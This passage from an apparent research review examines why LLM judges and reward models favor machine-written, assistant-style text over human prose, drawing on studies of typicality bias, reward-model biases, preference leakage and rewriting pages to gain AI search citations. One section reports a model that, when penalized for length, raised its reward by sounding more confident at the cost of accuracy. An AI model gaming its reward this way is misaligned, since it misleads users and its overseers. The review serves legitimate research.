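Some of the preference may be reasonable. Headings and lists help more with a calculation than with a story, and the preference was much stronger in math than in creative writing for every judge except Llama. Soumik doesn't break down the human choices by topic, so people might also prefer markdown for math.

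Soumik did not measure perplexity, so the markdown versions may also have been more predictable. But if predictability had as weak an effect as in the family experiment, they would have to be about 15 standard deviations more predictable to win 90% of the time on predictability alone. Even if the effect were three times as strong, they would have to be about five standard deviations more predictable.

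### What AI search engines cite

AI search engines make a similar choice when they decide which retrieved web pages to use in an answer. For *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues built three such engines from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. For each query, they gave the engine five pages and selected the two that differed most in how much of the answer cited them. One Gemini model explained why the engine had preferred one page to the other, and another merged thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules.

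The researchers gave each rule one or more keywords. They measured the overlap between two engines by dividing the number of keywords that appear for both by the number that appear for at least one. On research questions, the Gemini and GPT engines share 15 of 19 keywords, or 79%. The Claude engine shares 16 of 19 with each of the others, or 84%.

Fifteen keywords are common to all three engines. Five of them concern style:

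- neutral tone
- clear language
- logical structure, with headings and lists
- cohesive flow
- the conclusion at the beginning

The other ten concern content: cited sources, accuracy, current information, comprehensive coverage, specific evidence, explanations of causes, balanced viewpoints, practical steps, a focus on one topic, and all the context a reader needs. So most of the engines' shared preferences are for informative pages, which human readers presumably want too.

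The overlap is probably too high, because the same Gemini models wrote the rules for all three engines. Their instructions also named factors to consider, including completeness, structure, accuracy and conciseness, all of which reappear in the rules. But the method can produce quite different lists. For the Gemini engine, the keywords for shopping queries overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for two sets of more general queries.

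Wu and colleagues then tested the rules by having a model rewrite one of the five pages to follow them. On research questions, the page's share of the answer rose from about 20% to 44% with the Gemini engine, 35% with GPT and 31% with Claude. Other kinds of rewriting helped less. With the Gemini engine, making the page more fluent raised its share to 28%, and making it easier to understand raised it to 22%. Machine rewriting alone is therefore not enough to give a page a large advantage.

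The full rules require more evidence and broader coverage, so a rewritten page may contain more usable information than the original. The result shows that engines from different vendors reward many of the same changes, but not how much of the gain came from style.

### Traits that models share

Markdown can't fully explain the shared preference, because machine text also has an advantage where formatting matters little. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and machine stories about equally, but a model judge strongly favored the machine stories, with significant differences on all 11 dimensions of creativity. If style is responsible, it must include the prose as well as the formatting.

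When asked to select what would make a better story, the models in *Style over Story* (2025) favored elements of style over elements of content. Within style, they favored a general tone or mood over the manner of a particular author. They selected style less often when asked about their own capabilities, so their preference for style didn't simply reflect what they do well. The task was to choose elements for a story, which is different from judging a finished one.

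In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated well-known writers and politicians. The imitations tended to be more positive in tone than the originals, but their median perplexity, shown here, varied by vendor.

| Author imitated | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walt Whitman | 82 | 59 | 69 | 83 |
| William Wordsworth | 111 | 62 | 100 | 111 |
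| Donald Trump | 65 | 38 | 52 | 32 |

All three models' imitations of Trump were more predictable than the originals. In poetry, GPT-4o's imitations were much more predictable than the human text, but Claude's were no more predictable, which shows that a leading assistant of its time could write text as hard to predict as the human original. The models date from 2024 and were imitating other writers' styles, so the figures may not apply to ordinary assistant prose.

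Other patterns are specific to individual models, such as Llama 3 70B's opening compliments and Gemini's frequent use of "not merely". These could help a judge recognize a particular writer, but a preference shared by judges from several vendors more likely depends on traits their models share. Clear structure, broad coverage and a positive tone are candidates. To find out which of these matter, researchers would have to measure them and collect judges' verdicts on the same human and machine texts.

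### Why rewriting leaves several explanations open

When a language model rewrites a text, it changes more than the style. DeepSeek-V3's rewrites in the Chen experiment may have removed clues to authorship, made both answers about equally predictable, and evened out their quality. Each of these changes could reduce own-model preference. The researchers did not measure perplexity, so they could not tell whether the rewrites made the answers equally predictable.

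The experiments also mostly compare machine text with other machine text. The reworded human summaries in the résumé experiment are an exception. Most judges preferred them, which supports the idea that machine style can make judges prefer a text over human writing. But the model that reworded the summaries was also the judge, and nobody measured how predictable the two versions were.

### Varying style at fixed perplexity

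A better experiment would vary style and perplexity separately. Researchers could have a model write many versions of a product listing from the same facts, some in plain paragraphs and some in assistant style. They would then compute each version's perplexity under the judge, using the same prompt as in the judging task, and select versions with particular perplexities. The table shows what the two explanations predict for three comparisons.

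| First version | Second version | Familiarity predicts | Learned style predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, perplexity 6 | Assistant style, perplexity 6 | No preference | Second version |
| Plain, perplexity 6 | Plain, perplexity 3 | Second version | No preference |
| Plain, perplexity 3 | Assistant style, perplexity 6 | First version | Second version |

The third comparison is the most informative because the explanations predict opposite choices in it. If both perplexity and style matter, the first two comparisons would show how much each contributes.

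No published study appears to have run this experiment. Nik Khah and Bahreini came closest with their story pairs, which would have allowed the second comparison. But they had required in advance that every less predictable story score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence, with a median of at least 4, and their stories did not meet this requirement.

The same problem affects *What is Good?* (2026), which compared passages by famous authors with imitations written by the researchers. The style was similar, but only the originals could have been in a model's training data. DeepSeek gave the originals an average of 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. The imitations were also worse, as the paper acknowledges, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

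Choosing texts with equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equal quality either. In three incoherent stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini examined, the unpredictable words were not concentrated in the sentences that made no sense. People would therefore need to check the quality of every pair. Short factual texts, such as listings, should be easier to control than stories because they have no plot that could become incoherent.

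*Fairness or Fluency?* used pairs of rewritten answers that were identical except for a marked passage containing the answer itself. To keep the content constant instead, researchers could mark the facts, keep them word for word in both versions, and change only the text around them.

A pair whose perplexities match for Llama may not match for Qwen, so researchers would have to select pairs separately for each judge or find versions that match for all of them. They would also need the judge's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Markdown symbols for headings and lists are tokens too and can raise or lower a text's perplexity, so it would be safer to check that the perplexities match both with and without them.

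Selecting versions with matching perplexity could introduce a bias. If plain prose is usually less predictable than assistant prose, the selected plain versions will be unusually conventional and the assistant versions unusually original. Human ratings would show whether this makes one group better. To apply the result to the shared preference, the experiment would also need to compare each version with the original human listing and use judges from several vendors.

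## Reward models and the ratings they learn from

Rewriting experiments can show which traits a judge rewards, but not where it learned to reward them. The reward-model explanation is that human raters favor certain traits, reward models learn this preference and exaggerate it, post-training teaches the assistant to write with those traits, and the assistant then favors them when it judges. Researchers have tested the first three steps, mostly one at a time. There is much less evidence for the last step, that a model trained to write in a style also comes to prefer that style as a judge.

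### Typicality bias in ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favor conventional text even when it is no better than the alternative. They base this on findings from psychology that people tend to like what they have seen often and to trust what is easy to read. Their model of the reward is

reward = true quality + α × ln p(response | prompt) + noise

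Here p is the probability a base model assigns to the response, used as a measure of how typical the response is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more probable response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. If the average log-probabilities per token entered the calculation unscaled, an α of 0.57 would give a response with half the perplexity of its rival an extra 0.40 points, and it would win about 60% of the time.

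Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, however. A more predictable response may also be clearer, and that is a good reason to call it more helpful. Longer responses tend to have lower perplexity per token, so a preference for length could also raise α. The model also assumes that reward keeps rising with typicality, but Meister and colleagues found that most of the worst-rated texts were too predictable.

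The formula for the best model after preference training shows what a typicality bias would do:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. Among equally good responses, training raises each probability to the power γ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows this with γ = 3 for two invented models from different companies, each of which can tell four equally good jokes.

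| Joke | Model 1, before | Model 1, after | Model 2, before | Model 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 64% | 45% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 25% | 13% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| D | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The chance that both models tell the same joke rises from 31% to 55%, although neither company copied the other. This requires only similar base models and raters with the same bias. The real value of γ is unknown. The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

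Typicality bias could also explain why judges would rate predictable text higher, which the familiarity explanation does not. Judges might have learned this preference from raters. But in the story experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini, post-training added less than one point to any judge's preference for predictable stories. The raters' bias may therefore influence what models write without making them judge text by its predictability.

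### Machine prose and human readers

Preference data rarely shows whether people prefer machine prose to human prose, because both responses usually come from models. Experiments with ordinary readers test this directly, mostly with fiction.

*If the stories written by AI are more in line*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio in August 2026, described an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. The 1,682 participants rated short stories from a set of six. The AI stories scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. The researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written each story, so the experiment was not strictly blind. Believing that a person had written an AI story raised its rating by a further 3%. With only six stories, the result may depend on which ones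 the researchers chose.

Smaller studies have found similar results, with some exceptions. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without naming the authors. The readers rated the ChatGPT stories slightly higher on average. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve passages from research papers, and 20 experts in the field rated the new versions more understandable and more exciting. But Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, describes three earlier experiments in which readers generally found human stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's.

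Ratings also depend on who gives them. *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that writing experts preferred stories by people to those by an AI given simple instructions, while many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. After researchers trained the AI on books by real authors, even the experts often preferred its writing. Such training moves a model away from standard chatbot prose, so this result doesn't show that experts like that style.

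If people like machine-written prose, the judges' preference for it may partly reflect real quality, as the rival account holds. But the advantages in these studies are mostly modest and don't extend to every kind of text. In the Laurito experiment, people chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time, while models chose them 89% of the time. If ratings caused that gap, either models learned a preference from one kind of text and applied it to another where people don't share it, or something between the raters and the judge exaggerated the raters' preference.

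### Five traits that reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests for exaggeration by changing one trait at a time. Its researchers had a language model rewrite a GPT-4o answer to add length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one example, a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A second rewrite then removed the added trait. Because both versions had been rewritten, any traces that rewriting leaves should largely cancel out when the two are compared.

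The study used 100 questions for each trait, and three people judged each pair. Four open reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, scored the same pairs. The study also prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them.

Averaged over the five traits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for structure. The models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. Lists are among the most recognizable features of assistant style, but here the reward models hardly favored them more than people did. Soumik's two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, so the result also suggests that people like formatting more than those two did.

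The three prompted judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. Vagueness was also among the four reward models' largest disagreements with people, and they differed substantially on length too. The judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, whereas the reward models favored it no more than people did. The overlap on length and vagueness is limited support for the idea that judges get their preferences from reward models, although the companies behind the judges presumably used different reward models from these four to train them.

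All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, Skywork, so the researchers could look there for the source of the exaggeration. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters chose the response with a list structure 65.5% of the time when only one had it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices.

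Part of this difference comes from counting which version a reward model scores higher, which makes its preferences look more extreme than its scores are. Suppose the model learns the preference implied by the 54.4% and gives jargon a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points. If two versions differ only in jargon, the one with jargon always scores higher, so the model is counted as choosing it 100% of the time. People with the same preference would choose it only 54.4% of the time.

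Preference training would then amplify even this accurate score. With β = 0.1, a model that used jargon in half its answers would end up using it in 85% of them.

People's preference for jargon was also weaker in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. In ordinary data, jargon may often appear in better-informed answers, and a reward model can't distinguish a rater's preference for jargon from a preference for better information. Retrievers seem to learn to favor machine text from relevance labels in a similar way.

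The researchers then added training pairs in which the rejected response had one of the five traits and the chosen response did not, and trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. This is good evidence that the traits a reward model scores highly depend on its preference data. It is not direct evidence about human prose, because all the answers in the study were machine-written.

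### Length and formatting

Length was the first of these biases to attract much attention. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets, and that training on this data made models wordier. Benchmark developers then began to correct for length.

More recent studies cover other features. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted the response pairs in the RewardBench benchmark by whether the better response had more or less of a given feature. They also used RM-Bench, which has separate results for pairs where the more stylish response is better and pairs where it is worse. The table shows how often three reward models picked the better response.

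| Better response is | FsfairX (7B) | GRM (2B) | INF (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Shorter | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| The one with more exclamation marks | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| The one with fewer exclamation marks | 71% | 86% | 91% |
| More stylish (RM-Bench) | 88% | 87% | 93% |
| Less stylish (RM-Bench) | 50% | 46% | 52% |

Only FsfairX has a large length bias on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, all three models do well when style and quality agree but no better than chance when they conflict. RewardBench may contain more pairs with an obvious difference in quality, where a small bonus for style cannot change the result.

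In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with people's choices. Four of five reward models agreed with people on only 20% to 36% of these pairs, and the fifth on 51%. Because the researchers selected the pairs for this conflict, the figures don't describe ordinary comparisons. But they do show that these reward models tend to follow style over people's choices when the two conflict.

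Liu and colleagues then edited the last layer of each reward model to make it less sensitive to traits such as length and confidence. Average agreement with people rose from 33% to 51%, so the traits were part of the cause, but even the edited models were about as good as guessing on this set.

### From rewards to finished assistants

Researchers can test whether an assistant picks up a reward model's preferences by keeping the training the same and changing only the reward. Shinoda and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained the assistant on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the average length of the assistants' answers in characters.

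| Reward model used for training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| GRM | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| INF | 2,201 | 1,919 |
| FsfairX | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| GRM with a penalty for length | 1,571 | 1,400 |
| FsfairX with a penalty for length | 1,881 | 1,611 |

All three reward models made the answers longer, and FsfairX, which had the strongest length bias, lengthened them the most. Penalizing length in the reward made the answers shorter again, so the reward influences the finished assistant's style. But INF had almost no length bias on RewardBench and still made Gemma's answers nearly as long as FsfairX did, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to the effects of training.

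The experiment with edited reward models is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B with the original and edited versions of one of their reward models. Assistants trained with the edited version were less wordy and less flattering, at about the same quality. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the assistants, so the results could reflect some of the biases under study.

Assistants also learn by imitating example answers, so reward models may not be the only source of a common style. Which stage matters more seems to vary. One analysis cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that imitation preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. After DPO, the answers to a given question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions on a factual benchmark. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in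 LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison in which some model families lost the most variety during imitation and others during DPO. In the Nik Khah experiment, imitation made stories more predictable and DPO did not increase the effect.

Hamilton and Mimno, also cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Models from several vendors can pick up a habit like this if they train on the same examples, regardless of which outputs their reward models score highly.

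### Correcting one trait at a time

Developers know about length bias and often correct for it, which might be expected to weaken any common style. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why a correction may not have that effect. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a reward that charged for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

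With λ = 4, every additional 100 tokens lowers the score by 4 points. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

Length and confidence both tend to raise a reward model's score. If a correction penalizes length, the assistant trained on that score can still raise it by sounding more confident. A benchmark of existing answers can't detect this shift, because it appears only in the new text the assistant learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another trait. They also surveyed 30 published corrections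 and found none with the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

The correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduced disagreement with people on vagueness, jargon and length, but increased it from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection.

These results make it plausible that assistant style would survive many separate corrections, because its traits tend to occur together. They also suggest how vendors' styles could diverge. If one company penalizes length and another penalizes lists, their models may adopt different traits in place of the penalized ones.

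### Training data in common

Models from different vendors could also share preferences because they learned from the same text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a related effect, in which a judge favors models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, with each copy learning to imitate one model's answers. The three models that had written the answers then judged these "students" against one another.

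The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from its teacher and from the rival's teacher:

leakage = (rate from own teacher − average rate) / average rate

The score for a pair of students is the mean of their two values. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50% and the pair's leakage score is 20%.

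| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | −0.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

The score measures how much two judges disagree, so any preference they share cancels out. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies but hardly disagreed about each other's students. Shared standards would produce this result, although Gemini's disagreement with both shows that not all vendors share those standards equally.

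The effect also appeared when the judge was a model related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage was 23.6% when the teachers judged, 8.9% when the judges were close relatives such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% when they were from older series. Leakage was about 20% when the students learned from a model that had itself learned from the judge, so a preference can pass through an intermediate model with little loss.

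Self-recognition does not seem to be the reason. The judges identified their own students' answers between 30% and 53% of the time, which is at or below chance. A small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic traits, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, and from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama's and Gemini's. Style evidently accounts for some of the effect, though the rewriting could also have changed how predictable the answers were.

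Li and colleagues also found that leakage was 23.6% when the students imitated the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when the teacher chose between two sample answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. This suggests that a model's style spreads more easily through its text than through its judgments. But the comparison is somewhat biased against the reward-model explanation, because imitation replaces the student's way of writing, whereas choosing between two existing answers can only favor styles already present in them.

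Training on common data could give models from different vendors the same taste. Suppose two companies both train their assistants on answers from a third company's model, so that both assistants write somewhat like that model. If they also judge by the standards they learned to write by, each will favor text from all three models over human writing that lacks the style, even if no reward model is involved.

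Part of this is easy to confirm for open models. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were built on models from Google and Meta, but all four were trained on Skywork data, as were many of the best open reward models. Large companies usually don't disclose their training data, so how much of it they share is unknown. GLM-4.5's tendency to call itself Claude is consistent with training on Claude's output, but is only weak evidence of it.

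*Preference Leakage* gave the new training only to the student models, which never served as judges, so it doesn't test whether training on shared data changes which answers a judge prefers. Chen and colleagues came closer by training Llama and Qwen on the same chat data, but their test included no human-written answers.

### Testing the whole chain

Two experiments would test the explanation more directly than these separate results do, and the product descriptions from the Laurito experiment would suit both.

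One test would be to have reward models score the human and machine descriptions of each product. If reward models are the source of the judges' preference, reward models from several developers should score GPT-4's version higher far more often than people chose it, which was 36% of the time. *StoryAlign* comes closest to this test. It found that reward models often fail to score the better story higher when a human wrote it and a machine wrote the other.

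The other would compare a base model's judgments with those of its post-trained versions. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two of the judges in the product experiment, both have public base versions. If the base versions favored GPT-4's descriptions as strongly as the post-trained versions do, post-training would not be needed to explain the preference. If the preference appeared only after the model had imitated example answers, common examples would be the more likely source. If it appeared only after preference training, that would support the reward-model explanation. Telling the last two possibilities apart would require a model with public versions from each stage, such as OLMo-2 or Zephyr.

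Nik Khah and Bahreini compared those stages, but they used pairs of machine-written stories and focused on predictability. Chen and colleagues also used base models as judges, but measured only models' preference for their own text. Neither study shows when a preference for machine text over human text begins, though other researchers may have tested this more directly.

A base model that shows no preference might be unable to do the task, since it has not learned to follow instructions. The researchers could put a few solved examples in the prompt to help it, and check whether it can do the task by including some descriptions with their words shuffled, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did with stories. A lack of preference between the human and machine versions would be much more informative if the model reliably rejected the shuffled text.
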